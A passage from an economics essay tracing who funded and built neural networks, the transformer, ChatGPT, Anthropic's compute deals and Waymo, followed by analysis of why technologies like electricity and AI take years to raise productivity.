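Public money supported early research on neural networks, but companies now train the most capable AI models. Public laboratories mostly contribute things that AI companies lack, such as decades of experimental data, specialised equipment and scientists who can check whether a model's suggestion works. Automated equipment is important because a model that proposes thousands of experiments is of little use if technicians have to carry out each one by hand. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which had bought Zymergen, to develop an automated system for studying microbes that live without oxygen. The system won a 2026 award, and its developers say it replaces a slow manual process and produces much more data.

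The US government wants to connect such facilities through the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy must combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train AI models and use them to direct experiments. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies bring their models and chips, so here public laboratories are early users of privately developed products.

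The first investments total $320 million. Venture investors put more than a thousand times as much into American AI companies in the first half of 2026 alone. Even if the $320 million earned a 210% return, the top of Fieldhouse and Mertens' range, it would add about $670 million a year to output, or 0.002% of GDP. The mission could be worth much more if it makes the laboratories more productive, since their existing budgets are many times larger than these investments.

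If the usual delay holds, research money that Congress approved in 2026 would have its first clear effect between 2034 and 2041. AI might shorten that delay by speeding up experiments and analysis. It would do less to reduce the years agencies take to spend their budgets, or the time companies need to turn a published result into something they can sell.

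## Who built today's AI and driverless cars

University researchers did most of the early work behind language models and driverless cars, largely with public money. Established firms made the chips, invented the transformer and paid for much of the later work. A startup, OpenAI, turned language models into a mass product, but trained them on Microsoft's computers. The leading American driverless taxi company, Waymo, began as a project inside Google.

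### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early one at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, with money from the US Navy. It had one layer of adjustable connections and could not learn some simple patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to the error in the network's answer, then changes each connection slightly to make the error smaller. The Navy and a private foundation supported this work.

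Some established firms took an early interest in neural networks. Yann LeCun trained networks at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s NCR was selling banks machines that read cheques this way. But networks needed more data and computing power than most researchers had, and other methods often worked better. Many academics and companies lost interest, while Canadian public funders kept supporting Hinton's group at the University of Toronto.

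The computing power came from chips made for video games. Nvidia started in 1993 with venture capital and went public in 1999. Its graphics chips do the same simple calculation for many pixels at once, and training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its chips for other purposes. Ian Buck, who led that work, had built a forerunner as a doctoral student at Stanford, partly with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. But gamers paid for most of the chips' development.

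The data came from ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues started it at Princeton and continued at Stanford, with money from the National Science Foundation and from companies including Google and Microsoft. They paid thousands of people small sums through an Amazon website to check the labels. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

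In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five or six days, using two Nvidia cards made for gamers. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded companies that backpropagation, a training method then 26 years old, could work very well with enough data and computing power.

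### Google buys the researchers

Google came out of publicly funded research. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), a recorded event at Stanford, the engineering dean Jennifer Widom says that Sergey Brin and Larry Page worked there on a project that the National Science Foundation funded. Brin recalls that they tried to license their search method to existing internet companies and started their own company only when that failed.

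By 2013 Google was the established firm that others' inventions might threaten, and it bought AI companies early. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed a company with no products and auctioned it, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London startup founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, but its researchers had built a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen images.

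DeepMind's investors, including Peter Thiel's venture fund and Elon Musk, got their money out within a few years. Its researchers gained the use of Google's computers and could work for years without a product. They probably could not have done so for as long with venture capital, since a fund would have wanted to sell its stake. In 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

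### The transformer

Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose track of the beginning. In 2014 researchers at the University of Montreal added a mechanism called attention, which let a translation program look back at the most relevant words. Three years later, eight researchers who had worked together at Google removed the word-by-word reading altogether. They called the resulting design the transformer and published it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central calculation is:

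attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word gets three lists of numbers. Its query (a row of Q) represents the kind of information relevant to it, its key (a row of K) represents the kind it can supply to other words, and its value (a row of V) is the information it passes on. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of words, and dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, if a word had scores of 2 and 0 for only two other words, 88% of its new information would come from the first and 12% from the second.

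A chip can make these comparisons for all the words in a training text at the same time, so the transformer suited graphics chips much better than earlier designs did. The larger of the paper's two versions took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia chips, and it translated English into German better than any earlier program.

Google funded the research behind the transformer and published it openly. It also used the transformer itself, first in its translation service and then, from 2019, to interpret search queries. Both uses improved existing products, the kind of innovation to which Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute most productivity growth. It is an exaggeration to say that the transformer was in "relative hibernation" for years (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), but Google did not build a new mass product around it.

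### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's founders started the non-profit in 2015 partly because they worried that Google would control advanced AI. They announced pledges of $1 billion but received only about $130 million in donations. Sutskever had left Google to join them. Soon after the transformer paper appeared, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the design.

In 2018, Radford and others trained the first GPT model, a transformer with 117 million adjustable numbers, to predict the next word, or part of a word, in ordinary text. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could translate, summarise or answer questions after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages.

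Donations could not pay for models of this size. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion, much of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's own computers. In return Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use its models in products such as the Bing search engine and the programming tool GitHub Copilot. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

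ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, was a later GPT model further trained on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed this training method together. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. The startup's main contributions were betting early on scale and releasing the result to the public. Microsoft supplied most of the money in exchange for a large share of the gains.

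### Why Google did not launch first

People involved disagree about whether Google recognised the transformer's potential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he doubts anyone at Google realised what the transformer meant when the paper came out. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the paper, says his team could see the transformer's power and that Google could probably have built something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. Brin, whose account lies between theirs, says Google did not take the transformer very seriously, spent too little on computing for it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

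Google's managers gave a similar reason at the time. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it already had a chatbot called LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, took the same position.

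They had an obvious motive to describe a missed opportunity as prudence, but Google had been cautious before ChatGPT's success. Noam Shazeer, who also helped invent the transformer, left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Releasing a chatbot was also risky. Meta withdrew a science chatbot called Galactica in November 2022, three days after releasing it, because it wrote convincing nonsense. Google's February 2023 advertisement for its own chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

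A Financial Times article reproduced by Today in the Markets blames bureaucracy and notes that all eight authors have left the company. Their departures are weak evidence that bureaucracy was to blame, because after ChatGPT investors would have offered them a lot of money wherever they worked.

The replacement effect may also have mattered, but this is an inference. Google earned most of its profit from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. A chatbot also costs more to run than an ordinary search. In February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that chatbots would permanently lower profit margins in search, which would hurt Google far more than Microsoft. Brin, Dean and Pichai did not mention lost advertising as a reason in these statements, though they might not have wanted to say so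 in public.

The replacement effect cannot be the whole explanation. Amazon and Meta could read the same paper and had no search advertising on Google's scale to protect, yet neither was first to launch a successful chatbot. Fear of embarrassment explains more of what happened and is better supported by evidence.

### How Google caught up

Google moved quickly once it had a serious rival, as the replacement effect implies. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023, merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April, and released the first Gemini model in December. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Shazeer's startup, Character.AI, and to rehire him.

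Google's recovery took about three years. Analysts praised Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" the next month to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). By late 2026, Google's newest model was gaining market share and OpenAI's sales had stopped growing.

Brin credits three assets that Google had built before it needed them for chatbots: neural network research, very large data centres, and its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it had been developing for about 12 years. He also says it was partly luck that technically difficult work became so valuable. The record supports at least his point about the assets, since few companies had even two of the three.

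Like Seagate, Google shelved an invention and entered the market late, but it had far more resources. It could fund several years of catching up from its search profits and offer the result to its billions of existing users. Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). We can't test that claim, and Altman may overstate it because he enjoys describing how close his company came to losing.

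### What Anthropic and its suppliers give each other

Anthropic also depends on established firms, including two direct competitors. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it disclosed that it must spend at least $269 billion on computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

The total has changed with each version of the filing. The September figures below come from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), the October figures from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the November figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

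| Supplier | Draft reported in September | October 26 | November 2 | Contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion | mid-2033 |
| **Total** | **$252.5 billion** | **$269.4 billion** | **$276.2 billion** | |

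These are minimums, so if Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's computing than it promised, it has to pay the difference. It can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The three contracts make up about 31% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Some of the rest is less firm. For example, Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but from early 2027 either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

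Anthropic gets computing it could not have built in time, as well as money and customers. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions, Zinner reports.

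The suppliers get a customer that has to pay even if it uses less than it ordered. Sean calculates that the three minimum payments average about $34 billion a year, and that Amazon's equals about 19% of the future cloud sales it has under contract. The suppliers also keep part of what they charge for reselling Anthropic's models, use the models in their own products, and profit if their Anthropic shares rise. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from advertising, according to Rijo. As resellers, the suppliers can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which Anthropic lists as a risk, according to 龙.

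Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon's sales rise by $5 billion although no outside customer has paid anything. But Amazon's $18 billion, plus another $15 billion promised in stages as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones, would cover only 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

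The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. "Strategic business partners" hold most of the non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. The suppliers' control over computing probably gives them more influence than votes would. Almazora quotes Anthropic's warning that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

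The greatest danger to Anthropic is a fall in demand. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June it had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, 4% of what it owed the three suppliers by October. Its minimum payments to them average $34 billion a year, or 42% of revenue at October's sales. If sales halved, those payments would take 84% of revenue, before Anthropic paid its other suppliers or its staff.

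Sean puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, well above the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. The November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic also wants more control over its computing. It plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Tully reports that it will buy some of the chips for centres that other companies operate. It would still need established firms to make the chips.

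Anthropic developed Claude, though it relies on Amazon and Google for data centres. That reliance limits how fast Anthropic can grow, because it can sell no more AI than its suppliers' data centres can run.

### From desert races to driverless taxis

Driverless cars also began with public money. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ernst Dickmanns at the German military's university in Munich and a team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built vehicles that steered themselves on ordinary roads. The German government and European research programmes paid for much of Dickmanns' work, and DARPA paid for much of Carnegie Mellon's. By 1989, one of the Pittsburgh vehicles was steering with a small neural network.

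In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race 19 months later. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In the 2007 race, vehicles had to obey traffic rules on the streets of a disused air base, among other robots and human drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

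DARPA paid only $5.5 million in prizes for the three races, though it also paid to run them and gave grants to some teams. Established firms helped too. Volkswagen supplied Stanford's car, and General Motors (GM) was Carnegie Mellon's main partner in 2007. David Hall, the owner of a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, entered the early races himself and then developed a spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used.

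The races also brought together the people who later built the industry. Google started its project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's. Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, roughly 200 times DARPA's prizes. The project became Waymo, a separate company within Alphabet, in 2016. In 2020, 11 years after the project began, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. A venture fund that had invested in 2009 would have been due to return its investors' money by then.

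Google had no car business to protect, so the replacement effect gave it no reason to delay driverless cars. Its boldness with cars and its caution with chatbots fit that theory. But a company can also keep a test car away from the public for much longer than a chatbot can stay useful without users.

### The companies that gave up

Other companies spent heavily on driverless cars and then stopped. Uber hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2020 Uber handed the project to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in it. Ford and Volkswagen funded the startup Argo AI until they closed it in 2022. Apple bought the struggling startup Drive.ai in 2019 and abandoned its own car project in 2024.

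GM came closest to matching Waymo. It bought the startup Cruise in 2016, and by 2023 Cruise's driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. That October, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused it of withholding information about the crash. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

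Some startups survived. Amazon kept Zoox going after buying it, Nuro remains private, and Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025. In China, both Baidu, an established search company, and Pony.ai, a startup founded in 2016, operate driverless taxis. Few companies could afford to wait as long as Alphabet did. GM and Ford, both far older than Google, gave up, so being an established firm was not enough.

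By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The sample is large for injuries, but the company chose the comparison and has an interest in the result.

Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It also issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one at the end of November, according to Carscoops (2026).

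Waymo's ride service is tiny compared with the US economy. If an average ride costs $20, its half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year, or 0.0016% of US GDP. The miles in Waymo's safety analysis total less than one ten-thousandth of the miles Americans drive in a year.

### Who did each step

The table lists the main steps. "Public" means money from governments, including their research agencies.

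| Step | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | | |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | University researchers | Public and a foundation |
| Graphics chips and CUDA, 1993–2006 | Nvidia, a startup that became established | Venture investors, then gamers |
| ImageNet, from 2009 | Universities | Public, universities and companies |
| Contest result, 2012 | University of Toronto | Mostly public |
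| AlphaGo, 2016 | DeepMind, a startup that Google had bought | Google |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google, an established firm | Google |
| GPT models and ChatGPT, 2018–2022 | OpenAI, a startup | Donors, then mainly Microsoft |
| Gemini, from 2023 | Google | Google |
| **Driverless cars** | | |
| First self-steering vehicles, 1980s–1990s | Universities | Mostly public |
| Desert and city races, 2004–2007 | Mostly university teams | Public, universities and companies |
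| Google's project and Waymo, from 2009 | Google and Alphabet | Alphabet, joined by outside investors in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2013–2024 | A startup that GM bought | Venture investors, then mainly GM |

Governments paid for much of the research, but the money went to universities, and public laboratories carried out none of these steps. A count of what government laboratories invent would therefore miss nearly all of the effect of government funding here.

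### What two cases can prove

The histories of OpenAI and Waymo refute some sweeping claims about who innovates. OpenAI, a startup, brought a major technology to the public before the established firm that had invented its central component. In Waymo's case, an established firm worked on a radically new product for more than a decade. Both companies depended on research that governments had funded long before anyone could sell the results.

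But the table cannot show what share of innovation comes from each kind of organisation, because its rows are not equally important and there is no objective way to divide the work into steps. Startups would look more important if each GPT model had its own row, but they would fill only a tiny share of the rows if the table listed every university paper that led to the transformer.

It also covers only technologies that worked. In 1982 the Japanese government and the country's largest electronics companies began a ten-year programme to build a new generation of intelligent computers. The government spent about $400 million, and the machines had little commercial use. Someone who studied only that programme would conclude that public money and established firms are a poor way to develop AI.

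The table also doesn't show which steps were necessary. Other researchers were working on attention in 2017, so something like the transformer would probably have appeared without Google, perhaps a year or two later. It is harder to guess how long driverless cars would have taken without DARPA's races, because so many of the people who later worked on the cars trained and met through the races.

The two cases are not independent, either. Google is central to both, and both benefited from the same advances in neural networks and chips, so together they provide less evidence than two unrelated cases would. Both also consist largely of software, which a company can copy to millions of users or thousands of cars at little cost, so they would spread very differently from a new way of making steel.

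These histories help in estimating how fast AI will affect the economy, as long as the starting date is clear. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, but it came 36 years after the paper on backpropagation. Waymo opened its driverless service 16 years after the first desert race, and six years later it still provides a negligible share of American journeys.

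## Why a working product takes years to raise productivity

A product can work well and sell fast for years before it makes an economy more productive. Much of the delay occurs because the firms that buy the product have to reorganise work, train people and replace old equipment.

### What a firm has to change

Suppose an insurer's staff spend ten hours on a typical claim. Two hours go on reading documents and writing letters, and eight on inspecting damage, negotiating with garages and getting approvals. The insurer buys an AI model that makes the reading and writing ten times as fast. In general, if a technology speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the time needed falls from 1 to:

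new time = (1 − s) + s / k

Here s is 0.2 and k is 10, so a claim takes 82% as long as before, and staff can settle 22% more claims an hour. If the model did its part instantly, the increase would still be only 25%.

To gain much more, the insurer has to change the other eight hours. It could accept photographs instead of sending an inspector, or let the model approve small claims. But then it has to decide which claims are small enough, connect the model to the payment system, satisfy the regulator and retrain the people who used to approve claims. Even the 22% gain is only potential until the insurer settles more claims or uses fewer hours of work.

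### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that computers might be following the same slow path as electricity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to a retelling of David's argument on the history website HNN. But in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Steam engines still provided around 80% at the turn of the century, and electricity had overtaken them by 1920 (Devine, 1983). Electricity's share rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, 2003).

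In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. At first, many owners kept this layout and added electric motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the way people worked changed little.

The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

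Most owners waited to switch to electricity because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric one would cost $70,000 a year to run and $500,000 to build. Interest on the construction cost, at 8%, would add $40,000 a year, for a total of $110,000, so it makes sense to keep the steam-powered factory. When that factory wears out, a new steam-powered one would cost $400,000 to build, or $32,000 a year in interest, for a total of $132,000. Electricity is then cheaper, even though the technology hasn't changed, because the owner has to build a new factory either way.

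The gains were large when they came. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few unusual industries cannot explain the increase.

Learning how to use electricity was only one reason the gains took 40 years. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped raise industrial wages by 50% to 70% relative to prices and gave employers a reason to use workers better. Cheap power from large regional utilities became common only after about 1914, so many factories had to wait for a supplier. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also attributes delays partly to power transmission and financial markets. It found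 that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Individual factories could therefore gain well before the whole economy did, but there were too few of them to raise overall productivity much.

Other general-purpose technologies also took years to raise productivity, some longer than others. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Kishtainy adds that computers took less time, and expects AI to be faster than earlier general-purpose technologies if it follows the same pattern as computers.

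### How long technologies take to reach a country

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. The most widely cited estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

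They had no record of when each country adopted each technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country where use is still rising steeply must have started late. For steam and motor ships, they estimate adoption dates of 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The American lag was 25 years, counted from a 1788 steamboat patent.

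The average lag of 45 years is a poor forecast of when AI will raise American productivity. The average includes many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted most technologies much sooner. But the lag only runs until a country starts using a technology in earnest, which can be long before most of its firms use it.

Lags have become shorter. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the data to 31 technologies and find an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates.

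| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The last few rows probably exaggerate the trend. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and the list omits recent inventions that have not spread. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The lags depend, too, on the date chosen for each invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars in the 1890s.

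Among technologies invented before 1990, lags in advanced economies still fell by about 0.57% for each later year of invention. At that rate, a technology invented a century after another arrives in a little over half the time. This improvement is much slower than a comparison of railways with 4G would suggest. Solar power and electric cars also took far longer than the internet, perhaps because they need expensive equipment that lasts for decades.

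### Why measured productivity can fall first

A firm that reorganises itself is investing, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in 2021 how this can distort productivity figures, which first dip and later rise above their old level. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm sells $100 million of products a year. In the first year, it moves a tenth of its staff and equipment to redesigning how it works, and sales fall to $90 million. Its measured productivity drops by 10%. But the firm has also produced $10 million worth of new working methods, so its true output is still $100 million.

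In the second period everyone returns to normal work, and the new methods raise sales to $115 million. Measured productivity is now 15% above where it started, but this overstates the gain because it leaves out the firm's use of an asset that cost $10 million. Statisticians would count that use as an input if the asset were a machine. If wear and interest came to $3 million a year, the firm would be producing $115 million from $103 million of inputs, a true gain of about 12%.

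| | Before | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $90 million | $115 million |
| New working methods produced | none | $10 million | none |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 112 |

The New York Fed (2026) applies this curve to AI and adds that costs can rise during the change. It reports that AI firms' demand has been pushing up the prices of their inputs for two years, and that consumer electronics now cost more as a result.

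The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity hasn't risen yet, but people can also use it to defend a technology that doesn't work. If the firm in the example had wasted the $10 million, its measured productivity would have fallen by the same 10% in the first period, so an observer couldn't have told whether the investment was useful until the second period.

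### How many firms use AI

The best American data come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% said so (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", including marketing and accounting. The share of firms using AI jumped to 17.3% because the question was broader. By late September and early October 2026 it had risen to 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in just over three years.

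Large firms use AI most. The table gives averages of the six surveys up to early October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because an executive order changed the survey's wording. Since October 19, the survey's questions to firms have used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this used to be called AI.

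Industries differ in AI use about as much as firms of different sizes do. In early May 2026, the rate was 19.8% nationally, 39.7% in information (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, health care was slightly above average, at 27.6%.

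These measures count a florist who asked ChatGPT to write one advertisement in the past two weeks as a user, just like a bank that rebuilt its lending around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a longer census questionnaire to measure how extensively firms used AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one function. But 57% of the firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

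Individuals adopted AI faster than firms did. By November 2025, half of American adults used generative AI (models that produce text, pictures or code) outside work, up from 36% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The share of workers who used it at work rose from 33% to 41%.

That 41% is hard to reconcile with what firms report. Bonney and colleagues found that firms where at least some workers used AI employed 41% of the workforce, so both figures could be right only if every worker at those firms used it. The two surveys ask different questions, but it also seems likely that many people use AI at work without their managers knowing. A worker who does this may save an hour a week but can't change how the firm approves claims.

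### What firms have gained so far

AI can make people faster at some kinds of work. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. But when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), about nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

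Yet 69% of these firms used AI, a far higher share than even among large American firms in the census data. The surveys differ in whom they ask and how, so the true share depends heavily on what counts as use. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, it would save them 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

If the remaining tenth of firms had become 10% more productive, and all firms were the same size, productivity across the economy would have risen by about 1% over three years. The executives expect a larger rise at their firms over the next three years, averaging 1.4%, or just under half a percentage point a year. That would be valuable, but far too little to double normal productivity growth.

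Expectations like these may be too high. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives thought. But the gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, which may take longer to appear than cost savings.

Economists disagree about whether AI already shows up in national figures. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, after productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The blogger aleximas, who keeps a running review of the research, also saw signs of AI in the data after a large upward revision (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

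Two studies from the Federal Reserve system give reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the recent pickup in productivity growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a few industries.

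The doubters have the better case for now. AI probably did not double national productivity growth in 2025, since nine in ten executives had noticed no effect at their own firms. But it would also be normal for a very important technology to show little effect early in its spread, as electricity did in 1900.

### A drug that still has to be tested

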